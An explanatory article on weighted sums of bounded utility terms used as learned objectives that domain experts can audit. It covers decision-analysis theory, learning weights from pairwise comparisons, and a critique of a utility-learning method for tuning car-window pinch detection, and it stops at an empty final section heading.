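# Weighted sums of bounded utility terms as learned objectives that experts can audit

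## What a weighted sum of bounded terms is, and what its weights mean

A learned objective is a scoring function that a machine fits to examples, comparisons or ratings and then optimises. Engineers fit such functions to past designs, transplant researchers fit them to people's answers about which outcomes they prefer, and companies that train language models fit them to judgments of the models' answers. Mistakes in the objective carry over into whatever the system optimises, so people who know the subject matter have good reason to check the function, even if they know little about machine learning. They can check almost nothing in a function with millions of parameters, but a weighted sum of separate terms, each with a score between 0 and 1, gives them a list of curves and a list of numbers to inspect.

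Weighted sums of bounded terms are much older than machine learning. Decision analysts, who help organisations choose among options when several aims conflict, call such a sum an additive value function, and most of what is known about what its weights mean comes from their field. The sums can have many terms. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, describe a 1998 study for the US Air Force that compared 43 concepts for future systems using a sum of 134 terms.

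### The formula, with two houses as an example

Suppose that each option comes with n measured quantities, y₁ to yₙ. Each quantity has a utility term uᵢ, a curve that gives 0 to the worst level in the range under consideration and 1 to the best. Each term has a weight wᵢ, which is zero or positive, and the weights add up to 1. The total score of an option is

U(y) = w₁·u₁(y₁) + w₂·u₂(y₂) + … + wₙ·uₙ(yₙ) = Σ wᵢ·uᵢ(yᵢ)

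Because uᵢ lies between 0 and 1, the product wᵢ·uᵢ lies between 0 and wᵢ, and the sum of the products lies between 0 and the sum of the weights, which is 1. However extreme a quantity becomes, it cannot change the total by more than its weight. An optimiser gains nothing more by pushing a quantity past the end of its range, but the objective also does not distinguish between levels beyond that point. If the range for the cost of a house ends at £220,000, houses at £250,000 and £400,000 both score 0 on cost.

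A reviewer can start with the curves. In the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), one curve scores a crisis response service by the number of calls it can handle per hour. Going from 80 to 100 calls adds 50 points out of 100, while going from 180 to 200 adds about 10. Someone who has run a call centre can have an opinion about those gains without training in statistics. The reviewer can then read the weights and split any option's total into the contributions wᵢ·uᵢ to see where its score comes from.

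In *Multiattribute value elicitation*, Morton (2017) works through a buyer's choice among five houses. Two of the houses and three of the four criteria are enough to show the arithmetic. House 2 costs £180,000, lies in the middle one of three zones around the city centre and has 600 square feet. House 3 costs £130,000, lies in the outermost zone and has 700 square feet. The buyer gives cost a weight of 1.00, closeness 0.85 and size 0.50. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.35, makes them add up to 1, apart from rounding.

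| Term (worst to best level) | Weight | House 2 score | House 2 contribution | House 3 score | House 3 contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (£220,000 to £120,000) | 0.426 | 0.50 | 0.213 | 0.95 | 0.404 |
| Closeness (zone C to zone A) | 0.362 | 0.70 | 0.253 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Size (500 to 700 square feet) | 0.213 | 0.67 | 0.143 | 1.00 | 0.213 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.609 | | 0.617 |

House 3 has the highest total by a small margin, although it has the worst location in the range. Its low price makes up for its location. Decision analysts call this feature of sums compensation.

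Contributions need careful interpretation. The Government Analysis Function points out that such totals sit on an interval scale, like temperatures in Celsius, so their differences are meaningful but their ratios are not. The zero for closeness shows only that zone C is the worst zone in the range. If the scale had extended to a more distant zone D, both houses would have scored above zero for closeness. It is safer to break down the difference between two options' totals by term. For example, House 3 gains 0.191 over House 2 on cost and 0.070 on size, and loses 0.253 on closeness.

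Morton's full model has a fourth term, for whether the house has character, with a weight of 0.30 before normalisation. House 2 has character and House 3 does not. With that term included, House 2 scores higher, 0.653 to 0.547. A reviewer could approve every curve and weight in the table above and still pass an objective that picks the wrong house because it lacks the character term.

### What rescaling changes and what it leaves alone

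Multiplying every weight by the same positive number c multiplies every total by c, so the ranking of the options stays the same. This property is called scale invariance. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, describe it geometrically: a ranking can determine the direction of the weight vector but not its length. Normalisation is a convention for choosing that length. They use two such conventions, making either the weights or their squares add up to 1, while Morton sets the largest weight to 1 and states the others as fractions of it. Adding the same constant to every total also leaves the ranking unchanged.

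Rescaling only one term changes the objective's trade-offs. The ratio of two weights is the rate at which the objective trades one term for the other, so a gain of 0.1·wᵢ/wⱼ on term j makes up for a loss of 0.1 on term i. If someone replaces uⱼ with k·uⱼ and keeps the weights the same, the gain needed, measured on the original uⱼ, is divided by k. The old trade-offs return only if wⱼ is also divided by k.

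In practice this comes up when somebody edits a range. Suppose the designers of the house model extend the size range to 900 square feet, which halves every size score, so 700 square feet now scores 0.5. If they leave the weights alone, House 2 scores 0.537 and House 3 scores 0.511, which reverses their ranking even though the buyer's preferences haven't changed. To keep the buyer's trade-offs, the designers have to double the weight on size before normalising, from 0.50 to 1.00. The normalised weights then become 0.351 for cost, 0.298 for closeness and 0.351 for size. Size now has the same weight as cost, where before it had half, but the weights still represent the same preferences. The weight on cost has dropped only because the weights must sum to 1. Anyone comparing two versions of an objective should therefore look at the ranges first and then at the ratios of the weights.

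Negative weights add nothing new. For any positive a,

−a·u = a·(1 − u) − a

and 1 − u is the same curve turned upside down. A penalty of 0.4 on expensiveness is a weight of 0.4 on cheapness, minus a constant that affects no ranking. Requiring wᵢ ≥ 0 thus costs no expressiveness as long as curves may slope downwards, and it spares the reader from keeping track of signs.

### A weight is the value of a swing

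If one quantity moves from its worst level to its best while the others stay fixed, its term goes from 0 to 1 and the total rises by exactly wᵢ. Decision analysts call this move a swing, and a weight expresses only the value of its swing relative to the other swings. A weight therefore has no meaning unless both ends of the range are specified. Morton compares the separate scales to currencies and the weights to exchange rates between them.

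Morton considers it meaningless to ask how important one criterion is relative to another, although people can answer the question and most would explain a weight as the importance of a criterion. Nobody can say in general whether money matters more than lives, but a transport ministry can say how much it would pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives. The British government's supplement *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) gives the example of a family choosing a car. If all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight, even though it sounds as if it deserves a very high one, because the swing from the least safe car to the safest is negligible.

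That example takes its range from the cars on the list. The Government Analysis Function calls this a local scale, in contrast to a global scale, whose ends are fixed regardless of the options. A learned objective usually has to score unseen options, so it needs global scales. On a global scale, the safety term can rightly have a high weight and still have little influence on a choice among cars that hardly differ in safety, which a reader could not tell from the weight alone.

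To find the weights, an analyst asks about swings directly. Morton has the buyer imagine a house at the worst level on everything and a fairy godmother who offers to improve one thing at a time. The order of the wishes ranks the swings, and the buyer then says how much each swing is worth as a fraction of the first. To avoid fractions, the analyst can instead offer a cheap, cramped house (£120,000 and 500 square feet) and an expensive, roomy one (£220,000 and 700 square feet), then raise the price of the cramped one until the buyer no longer cares which to take. If that happens at £180,000, which scores 0.50 on the cost curve, the whole swing in size is worth half the swing in cost, so the weight on size is half the weight on cost. A wider range should always bring a greater weight, but in the experiments of *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*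 people adjusted their weights less than they should have.

Because weights rest on judgments like these, analysts vary them to see how the results change. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives an example in which Option A beats Option C by 85 points to 78.5 under weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent, but Option C wins by 83 to 82.5 under weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent. Two people who disagree only mildly about the second criterion's weight could therefore choose differently. Other options cannot win under any weights, even when no single rival is better on every criterion.

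### When preferences fit a sum

A weighted sum can represent only some preferences. For rankings of sure outcomes, the deciding condition is preferential independence, which requires that trade-offs between some quantities not depend on the levels of the rest. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, illustrate it with four quantities. Someone who likes (3, 1, 5, 7) at least as well as (4, 1, 6, 7) must also like (3, 2, 5, 8) at least as well as (4, 2, 6, 8). The two options in each pair have the same second and fourth quantities, and only those shared levels change between pairs. A sum requires this condition because the shared terms cancel when one total is subtracted from the other.

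Conversely, with three or more quantities that matter, and some technical conditions such as continuity, preferential independence guarantees that a sum exists. Masazo Sono, Wassily Leontief and Paul Samuelson reached versions of this idea separately in the 1940s, using calculus. Debreu's 1960 paper, *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, derives its result from a theorem about three families of parallel lines in a plane. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, covers the condition at length. An analyst only needs to test whether every pair of quantities is independent of the rest, because this implies independence for all the other subsets. Smith and Dyer note that once the ends of the ranges are set at 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1, only one set of curves and weights represents a given set of preferences.

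Violations occur in everyday choices. *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) describes a diner who prefers steak tonight if there will be chicken tomorrow, and chicken tonight if there will be steak tomorrow. No single score for tonight's steak can be right in both cases. Morton's house buyer wants a park or a swimming pool nearby, and once she has one she cares much less about the other. He suggests replacing the two terms with a single term for places to exercise. The Government Analysis Function's rule of thumb is that if an expert in a meeting is reluctant to judge one criterion because "it depends" on another, the analyst should treat this as evidence against using a sum.

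With only two quantities, a weaker kind of independence can hold while the sum still fails. Fishburn's example lets x be 1, 2 or 3 and z be 1, 3 or 5, and ranks the pairs by x·z + xᶻ. More of either quantity is always better, whatever the level of the other, so each quantity looks well behaved on its own. But (2, 1) ties with (1, 3) at 4, and (1, 5) ties with (3, 1) at 6. If the ranking came from a sum f(x) + g(z), these ties would give

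f(2) + g(1) = f(1) + g(3)
f(1) + g(5) = f(3) + g(1)

Adding the two equations and cancelling gives f(2) + g(5) = f(3) + g(3), so (2, 5) would have to tie with (3, 3). But (2, 5) scores 42 and (3, 3) scores 36. Checking that every term rises or falls as it should is therefore a weak test.

Smith and Dyer's main point is that even where a sum exists, its curves may differ from the ones people draw when asked. They imagine a person who values a life at q·√l·c, where q is quality of health, l is the number of years and c is the value of what the person consumes each year. Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum ln q + ½·ln l + ln c, which ranks lives in the same order. If an analyst asks which quality of health lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person will naturally answer 0.6, but the answer has to be about 0.447 for the sum to work. To get that answer, the analyst would have to find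 the level of health for which the person would give up as many years of life to go from 0.2 to that level as to go from that level to 1. Smith and Dyer say that almost no one does this in practice.

The error is large enough to reverse a ranking. If we take the natural answers at face value, keep consumption the same, and give quality and years equal weights, two years in perfect health score 0.60 and eighteen years at a quality of 0.4 score about 0.43. By the person's own formula, the first life is worth 1.41 and the second 1.70, in units of c.

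The natural answers assume a further condition, difference independence, under which an improvement in one quantity is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. The condition fails for health and length of life, because better health is worth more to someone with longer to live. An expert who judges whether a single curve bends in the right place relies on the same condition, usually without knowing it. Some economists distrust such judgments altogether, because no choice a person makes reveals that one improvement is bigger than another. Smith and Dyer quote Mark Machina, who would respond to a question about which improvement is bigger by asking what it meant. They also try putting a price on each improvement instead, and find that the usual shortcuts for doing so rely on the same assumptions.

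The logarithms also fail when duration is zero. Morton points out that a life extension of zero years has no value, however good the health. Quality therefore doesn't matter at zero years, so there is no trade-off between quality and duration, and no sum of bounded terms can represent the preference.

Choices under risk demand more than preferential independence. Here the objective has to rank gambles by their expected score, and a transformation such as the logarithm, which leaves the order of sure outcomes alone, can change the order of gambles. The stronger condition is additive independence, which Fishburn set out in an earlier paper, *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), in terms of pairs of gambles between which a person must be indifferent. His book has a vivid case with two years of income. The first gamble gives an even chance of $5,000 in both years or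 $100,000 in both years. The second gives an even chance of $5,000 then $100,000, or $100,000 then $5,000. In each gamble, each year has a one-half chance of each income, so for any sum the expected scores are equal:

½·[u₁(5,000) + u₁(100,000) + u₂(5,000) + u₂(100,000)]

where the weights are inside the terms. Fishburn suspected that many people would prefer the second gamble, which guarantees one good year. Anyone who does has preferences that no sum of yearly terms can represent. When every combination of levels is possible, indifference in all even-chance gambles of this type is also sufficient for the additive form. An optimiser that maximises the expected value of a weighted sum will accordingly be indifferent to whether bad results on different terms arrive together or separately, as long as the chances on each term stay the same. For a hospital or a power grid that is a substantial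 assumption.

Fishburn warned that additive utilities may not exist in situations where they would be convenient. To find out whether they do, he suggested either trying hard to construct a violation of additivity, or collecting a person's stated preferences, writing each as an inequality between sums, and checking whether any set of numbers satisfies all of them.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

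Fishburn's inequalities are also a way to learn. Suppose that the three curves in the house example are settled and that a buyer, looking at those three quantities alone, picks House 2 over House 3. Her weights must then satisfy

0.70·w(closeness) > 0.45·w(cost) + 0.33·w(size)

where the numbers are the differences between the two houses' scores. With cost at 1.00 and size at 0.50, closeness has to exceed about 0.88, which rules out the 0.85 in Morton's model. Each answer cuts away all the weights on one side of a plane, and a learner can keep asking until the region that remains is small.

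People answer inconsistently, above all when two options are nearly equal, and one wrong answer can cut away the true weights for good. Zilberstein and colleagues allow for this with a margin δ: an answer in favour of x over y implies only that the total of x is no more than δ below the total of y. The more common approach is a pairwise preference model, in which the probability of preferring one option rises with the difference between the two scores:

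P(a preferred to b) = σ(β·[U(a) − U(b)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that equals one half at zero and approaches 0 and 1 at the extremes. The positive number β controls how strongly a difference in scores affects the choice. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. With β = 10, House 3's tiny lead in the three-term example gives it a 52 per cent chance of being chosen. In the four-term model, House 2 has a 74 per cent chance.

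Scale invariance no longer holds here, because multiplying all the weights by ten makes the predicted answers much more decisive, even though it leaves every ranking unchanged. Normalised weights keep U between 0 and 1, so no two options can differ by more than 1. Without β, the model could therefore never give a preference more than a 73 per cent probability, even for the best conceivable option against the worst. Learners therefore fit the products β·wᵢ as free, non-negative numbers. These sum to β, and dividing them by β gives the normalised weights. A reviewer who sees only the normalised weights can't tell how consistent the answers were.

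To learn the weights is to find the values that make the recorded answers most probable. For each answer, let dᵢ be the score of the chosen option on term i minus the score of the rejected one. The learner minimises

−Σ log σ(β·Σ wᵢ·dᵢ)

where the outer sum runs over the answers and the inner one over the terms. With fixed curves this is logistic regression on the differences dᵢ, one of the best understood problems in statistics, and it has no false optima in which a learner could get stuck. Each answer pushes the product β·wᵢ by an amount proportional to (1 − p)·dᵢ, where p is the probability that the model gave to that answer beforehand. A buyer who chooses House 2 when the three-term model gave it 48 per cent pushes the weight on closeness up and the weights on cost and size down. An answer that the model already expected with near certainty changes almost nothing.

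The learner uses only the differences dᵢ between the options. If the houses that people compared hardly differed in size, the data contain almost no information about the weight on size, and the fitted weight may be close to arbitrary. If cheap houses in the sample were always small, the data determine one combination of the weights on price and size much better than either weight alone. A reviewer therefore needs to see the pairs as well as the weights. When the learner fits the curves too, it can recover only the products wᵢ·uᵢ, up to a constant for each term, and the split into a curve and a weight depends on where someone sets the ends of the range.

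A learner will also return weights for preferences that do not fit a sum. Given answers from Fishburn's diner, it would assign tonight's steak a compromise value that looked like any other weight. The failure would show up in the answers that the fitted model predicts badly, so an audit should include those answers, preferably including some that the learner did not use in fitting.

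## An engineering objective learned from past designs and expert rules

Pinch detection stops a closing car window, or a similar moving part, when it meets a hand. Engineers at Continental, a German car-parts company, tune such a system by setting 15 control parameters and judging the result by 9 measured outputs, and they have to repeat this for each product variant. A computer could take over the search for good settings if it had a single number to maximise. The experts can tell a good result from a bad one but usually can't write down the function behind their judgment.

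Khan, Dietrich and Wirth (2022), in *Efficient Utility Function Learning for Multi-Objective Parameter Optimization with Prior Knowledge*, learn that function from records of past designs and from general statements by experts. They collect everything they need from the experts at the start, whereas other methods take more of the experts' time. An optimiser can compute the Pareto front, the set of designs that cannot improve on one output without getting worse on another, but an expert then has to pick one. Preferential Bayesian optimisation uses an expert's choices between pairs of results to decide which designs to try next, so the expert has to stay available throughout.

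Their August 2022 version contains the formulas and the detailed results. In 2025 the team, now with Tanmay Chakraborty, published a four-page revision, *Efficient Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Historical Examples*, at GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation.

### The curve for one output

The objective is a weighted sum with one term for each output. In the 2022 version, a term first rescales its output y to the range between two bounds,

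s = (y − y_min) / (y_max − y_min)

and then turns the result into a score:

u(y) = min(1, max(0, m·((s − b)/d)ᵖ))

The offset b is the point on the rescaled range where the score reaches zero. The distance d is the length of the sloping part, and the power p sets how much that part curves. The direction m is 1 for a rising term and −1 for a falling one. The min and max keep the score between 0 and 1.

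Suppose that an output can run from 0 to 100 and that its score should change only between 20 and 70. A rising term then needs b = 0.2 and d = 0.5, and a falling term needs b = 0.7 and d = 0.5. The formula gives these scores:

| Output | Rising, p = 1 | Rising, p = 3 | Falling, p = 1 | Falling, p = 3 | Falling, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
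| 30 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 45 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows an error in the printed formula. Where a falling term should score above zero, s is smaller than b, so the formula raises a negative number to the power p. If p is odd, the result is negative and m = −1 makes it positive, as intended. If p is even, the result is positive, m makes it negative, and the max turns every score into zero. With a power such as 1.5, the result is not a real number. Among whole powers, falling terms therefore work only with odd ones, although the paper describes p as a free parameter that can vary within a range. Rising terms have a smaller problem. With p = 2, an output of 0 scores 0.16 instead of 0.

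Limiting the score before applying the power repairs both cases:

u(y) = [min(1, max(0, m·(s − b)/d))]ᵖ

This version works for any positive power and gives the same scores as the original for p = 1 and p = 3. The error could not show up in the 2022 version's experiments, because they used a power of 1 and every simulated expert preferred higher outputs.

Industrial statisticians have used a bounded falling curve without this defect since 1980, when Derringer and Suich published their desirability functions. *Multiple responses*, a page in the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, gives the curve as ((y − U)/(T − U))ˢ, where T is a low enough value and U is the highest acceptable one. Both differences are negative between T and U, so their ratio is positive and can be raised to any positive power s. Derringer and Suich combine the scores by a geometric mean, which limits how far a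 high score can offset a low one. In their example, a tyre compound scores 0.34, 1.0, 0.49 and 0.76 on four properties, which gives an overall score of 0.596. If the 0.34 fell to 0, the overall score would be 0, while an equally weighted sum would still give 0.56.

Khan and colleagues chose their formula over the more common min(1, max(0, a·sᵖ + b)) mainly because the common formula's parameters don't directly show where the slope starts and ends. With a = 2 and b = −0.5, the slope runs from s = 0.25 to 0.75 when p = 1, but from 0.50 to 0.87 when p = 2, so changing p to adjust the bend also moves both ends. The parameter a also sets both direction and steepness, so an expert who knows only that lower is better cannot enter that separately.

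They also object that a term of the common kind may never reach 1, but their own terms can have the same problem. A rising term with b = 0.5, d = 1 and p = 1 scores only 0.5 at the upper bound. If its weight is 0.4, going from the worst level in the range to the best adds only 0.2 to the total, so the weight is twice the value of that change. They advise against forcing each term to reach 1 during learning because the constraints make the search harder. Designers can correct the terms afterwards by stretching each curve until it reaches 1 and dividing its weight by the same factor.

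### What the experts fix and what the data decide

The bounds come from experts or from the lowest and highest values on record. Khan and colleagues give two reasons for not learning them. First, a learner would have to keep y_min below y_max, which rules out half of the possible combinations. Second, if it started with the same assumptions about both bounds, sparse data would leave them close together, which produces an unreasonably steep curve. Learned bounds would also be redundant with b and d. The curve that rises between 20 and 70 can be described by b = 0.2 and d = 0.5 on a range of 0 to 100, or by b = 0 and d = 1 on a range of 20 to 70, and both descriptions would fit any data equally well.

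Experts usually also know the direction, meaning whether a higher or lower value of an output is better. Stating it takes little effort and rules out half of the possible curves for that output. Nine outputs have 512 possible combinations of directions, and nine such statements leave only one.

The weights and the remaining details of the curves come from pairwise preferences between past designs. Experts can give one rule that ranks all the designs, and the ranking determines the preference in every pair. For thirty designs, one rule replaces 435 separate comparisons. For a similar purpose, *LILO* (2025) uses a language model to turn an expert's written feedback into pairwise preferences, which a statistical model then learns from.

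Rules can disagree, though. If one rule prefers design A to design B and another prefers B to A, the learner's loss for the two answers is

−log σ(x) − log σ(−x)

where x is the difference between the two total scores. This is smallest at x = 0, so the learner tries to make the designs tie. Suppose that one rule ranks designs by speed alone and another by accuracy alone. On the pairs where they conflict, the learner looks for weights that cancel a typical difference in speed against a typical difference in accuracy. Those weights depend on how much past designs happened to vary, and no expert has to have agreed with the resulting trade-off. A reviewer should therefore see the rules and the conflicting pairs, and should ask whether the experts meant each rule to count equally.

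### Why they keep thousands of functions

Khan and colleagues draw a large sample of parameter sets from the posterior distribution, in which a set appears more often the better it explains the preferences. They run four sampling chains in parallel, keep 20,000 of the resulting functions, and score a design by its average over all of them. They expect that using only the parameters that make the preferences most probable would overfit, because companies have few past designs on record. They also sample because they assume that the expert's real function is more complicated than any their formula can produce.

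Averaging the scores gives different results from averaging the parameters. If half of the functions have a power of 1 and half have a power of 3, a design halfway along the slope scores 0.5 in one half and 0.125 in the other, for an average of about 0.31. A function with the average power, 2, would give it 0.25. Averaging the scores can also produce a curve that no function in the sample has. If one straight slope runs from 0 to 0.5 and another from 0.25 to 0.5, their average rises slowly at first and then faster.

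The authors suggest that the full posterior lets the expert's function contain interactions between outputs that their formula can't represent directly. But an average of sums is still a sum. For sampled weights wᵢ and curves uᵢ,

average of Σ wᵢ·uᵢ(yᵢ) = Σ (average of wᵢ·uᵢ(yᵢ))

and each part on the right depends on one output only. Averaging allows more shapes for each curve, but the value of one output still cannot depend on another. For an audit this is convenient. Designers can draw the 20,000 functions as a single averaged curve for each output, and the height of that curve gives its effect on the total. A list of average values for b, d and p would be misleading, because those averages do not describe the function that the optimiser uses.

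### What scaling the weights afterwards does

Khan and colleagues argue that their objective is interpretable because experts can analyse each term on its own and because the total stays between 0 and 1. People expect a score to have this range because it lets them call a result relatively good or bad. The researchers learn positive weights without fixing their sum, then rescale them to add up to 1. Fixing the sum from the start would make most combinations of weights invalid and change how well the model fits the preferences.

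As in any pairwise preference model, rescaling the weights changes a single function's predicted probabilities but not its ranking of designs. With learned weights of 3 and 1, two designs that differ by 0.5 on the first term and not at all on the second have total scores that differ by 1.5. The predicted probability that the expert chooses the higher-scoring design is σ(1.5), or about 82 per cent. Rescaling the weights to 0.75 and 0.25 reduces the difference to 0.375 and the probability to about 59 per cent. Designers can preserve the original probabilities by publishing the sum of the learned weights, here 4, with the rescaled ones.

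With many sampled functions, rescaling can even change which design ranks first. Suppose the sample contains two functions, with weights (4, 0) and (0, 1). Design A scores 0.5 and 0.2 on the two terms, and design B scores 0.2 and 0.9.

| | Average weights | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the functions as learned | (2, 0.5) | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Rescale each function, then average | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.35 | 0.55 |
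| Average, then rescale | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Design A wins unless each function is rescaled separately. The 2022 description leaves open which order was used. Boutilier (2003) had already pointed out the general problem that when a system averages over uncertain utility functions, its decisions depend on exactly how it represents each one.

Neither order is obviously right. Without rescaling, the function with weights (4, 0) has four times as much influence as the other. Its larger weights mean only that it predicts more consistent answers, which is a poor reason to give it more influence over the design. The size of the weights can also depend on the set-up. In the simulations the preferences contain no errors, so whenever a function orders every pair correctly, multiplying its weights by ten makes the data more probable. Only a limit or a prior assumption stops the weights from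 growing, and the designers choose that limit. *DT-PBO* (2025), which learns preferences with decision trees, has a related ambiguity because its fit depends only on the ratio between the assumed noise in the answers and the assumed spread of the scores.

The argument about good and bad scores also has a weakness. In WATER, one of the team's test problems, the simulated expert also scores designs between 0 and 1, but the best of ten million random designs scored only 0.413. An engineer who saw a score of 0.41 would probably think the design was poor, although it was about as good as any the search had found. Anyone reporting a bounded total should also give the best score a design can realistically reach.

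### How many examples the learner needs

The 2022 version tests the method on four problems. ZDT3 and DTLZ2 are standard mathematical benchmarks with two and three outputs, respectively. CAR, on side impacts in car crashes, has three outputs, and WATER, on water resource planning, has five. In each problem, a known formula stands in for the expert. The method learns from 10, 20 or 50 examples and the formula's ranking of every pair (45 pairs for 10 examples, 1,225 for 50).

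Khan and colleagues compare three kinds of sum. The linear version uses straight lines instead of the curves described above. The adaptable version uses those curves but has to learn their directions and gets only general bounds. The informed version gets the directions and tighter bounds from the expert. They also test two flexible models, a ranking support vector machine and a Gaussian process, which score a design by its similarity to known ones. The Gaussian process also estimates the uncertainty of its scores.

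To measure success, they rank 10,000 random designs with the expert's formula and with the learned function, and compute Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.88 means that they agree on 94 per cent of pairs, and a tau of 0 means that the learned function does no better than chance. These are the 2022 results for 10, 20 and 50 randomly drawn examples, averaged over five trials, with posterior averaging for the three sums:

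| Problem | Linear | Adaptable | Informed | Support vector machine | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDT3 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.64 | 0.45, 0.85, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.93, 0.94 | 0.78, 0.87, 0.87 | 0.70, 0.76, 0.77 |
| DTLZ2 | 0.71, 0.69, 0.82 | 0.74, 0.74, 0.91 | 0.80, 0.92, 0.94 | 0.85, 0.89, 0.92 | 0.81, 0.86, 0.90 |
| CAR | 0.08, 0.18, 0.40 | 0.43, 0.70, 0.68 | 0.64, 0.77, 0.80 | 0.45, 0.54, 0.66 | 0.42, 0.60, 0.68 |
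| WATER | 0.54, 0.67, 0.74 | 0.53, 0.63, 0.77 | 0.56, 0.65, 0.77 | 0.66, 0.78, 0.89 | 0.64, 0.77, 0.86 |

The experts' statements help most when examples are scarce. On ZDT3, the informed version outperforms the adaptable one by 0.43 with 10 examples but by only 0.03 with 50. It also outperforms both flexible models on ZDT3 and CAR at every sample size, and on DTLZ2 with 20 or more examples. On WATER, the flexible models do better than the informed version at every sample size, and with 20 examples even the linear version does slightly better. The published tables don't report the spread across the five trials, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

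Much of the informed version's success with small samples comes from averaging over the posterior. With 10 examples on ZDT3, the single most probable function reaches a tau of 0.52, and the posterior average reaches 0.88. On DTLZ2 the figures are 0.36 and 0.80. With 50 examples the gap almost closes on both problems, and the single function reaches 0.91 on ZDT3 and 0.89 on DTLZ2. The linear version hardly benefits from averaging because it has no curve parameters to be uncertain about.

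The tests favour the informed version in two ways. Its bounds and directions come from the formula used in place of an expert, so they are always correct, whereas a real expert may misjudge the range that matters. The flexible models received the same ranges but not the directions, which they could have used. Wang, Branke and Poloczek learn preferences with an ensemble of neural networks that takes monotonicity into account. *Conditioning Gaussian Processes on Almost Anything* (2026) adds monotonicity to a Gaussian process and improves on the original process in all six problems tested. The 2022 comparison therefore can't show how much of the advantage comes from using a readable sum and how much from giving the learner the direction in which each output should go.

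In the abstract of the 2025 version, the team claims that the method outperforms standard Gaussian processes and BOPE across four domains. BOPE is a framework from Lin, Astudillo and colleagues' *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022), in which an expert compares real or hypothetical outcomes between rounds of experiments. In the 2022 rankings, the Gaussian process wins on WATER at every sample size, so the claim that the method outperforms Gaussian processes must rest on the later experiments.

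### Which simulated experts a sum cannot match

Some of the formulas that stand in for the expert multiply outputs together. A product alone doesn't violate additivity, because its logarithm is a sum, as with Smith and Dyer's formula for the value of a life. Bounded terms can approximate that sum except when an output is near zero, where the logarithm has no lower limit.

Adding something to the product changes this. The expert in CAR uses

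0.3·f₁·f₂ + 0.7·(2·min(0.5, f₃))²

with each output rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Compare a design with f₁ = 1 and f₃ = 0.2 to one with f₁ = 0 and f₃ = 0.3. If f₂ is 1 for both, the first design wins by 0.412 to 0.252. If f₂ is 0.2 for both, the second wins by 0.252 to 0.172. The trade-off between f₁ and f₃ depends on f₂, so preferential independence fails and no weighted sum can get both comparisons right, whatever its curves.

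WATER goes further:

0.2·f₁·f₂ + 0.4·f₃·f₄ + 0.4·(2·min(0.5, f₅))²

In WATER, products carry 60 per cent of the weight, compared with 30 per cent in CAR. With 50 examples, the three kinds of sum reach between 0.74 and 0.77, while the support vector machine reaches 0.89. This gap would be expected if the sums were approaching the limit of what they can express, in which case more examples would help them little. The evidence is only suggestive, because WATER also has more outputs than the other problems, and in CAR the informed sum beats the flexible models despite the interaction.

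An expert would not find the problem by reading the terms. A sum fitted to WATER gives f₁ a smooth rising curve, and an expert who agrees that more f₁ is better has no reason to object, although the expert's own formula gives f₁ no value when f₂ is zero.

Designers who find such an interaction can use other readable models. *DT-PBO* fits a shallow decision tree to pairwise preferences. The tree can split the designs by f₂ first and then treat f₁ differently in each branch. On eight benchmark functions, *DT-PBO* found preferred designs at a rate competitive with Gaussian processes, and it did best on rugged functions. Designers can also make a Gaussian process readable by restricting it to a sum of separate curves, but it then has the same limit on interactions.

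### When the records contain only good designs

Companies tend to keep their final designs and discard the failed attempts. To imitate this, Khan and colleagues generated 1,000 random designs for each past product variant and gave the learner only the best one. Most results in the 2022 version got worse. With 10 examples, the informed version still reached a tau of 0.88 on ZDT3 and rose to 0.87 on DTLZ2, but it fell from 0.56 to 0.42 on WATER and from 0.64 to 0.06 on CAR. A tau of 0.06 means 53 per cent of pairs were ordered correctly. The flexible models also got worse, with the Gaussian process dropping from 0.81 to −0.18 on DTLZ2, which is worse than guessing.

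More examples did not reliably help, because good designs cover only part of the range of outputs. Where there are no examples, the bounds, direction and formula mostly determine a curve's shape. A reader can't tell which part of a smooth curve from 0 to 1 rests on data, so designers should mark the levels of past designs on each curve. The paper recommends recording every trial, including failures.

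A function that ranked random designs poorly could still lead to a good design. The team used functions learned from 10 examples as the target for 800 steps of Bayesian optimisation on a new product variant, then scored the best design with the expert's formula. On CAR, the informed function learned from good designs alone led to a score of 0.803, compared with 0.388 for the adaptable version and 0.310 for the linear one. The best of ten million random designs scored 0.816. The team thinks the experts' bounds and directions steered the search towards good designs, where the function had examples to learn from.

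On WATER, no version scored above 0.208, about half of the 0.413 that random search had found. On DTLZ2, every version scored between 0.700 and 0.702, so this problem doesn't distinguish between them. The 2022 version reports no optimisation results for the flexible models, so it is unclear whether their better rankings on WATER would have led to better designs.

### Pinch detection, and what nobody tested

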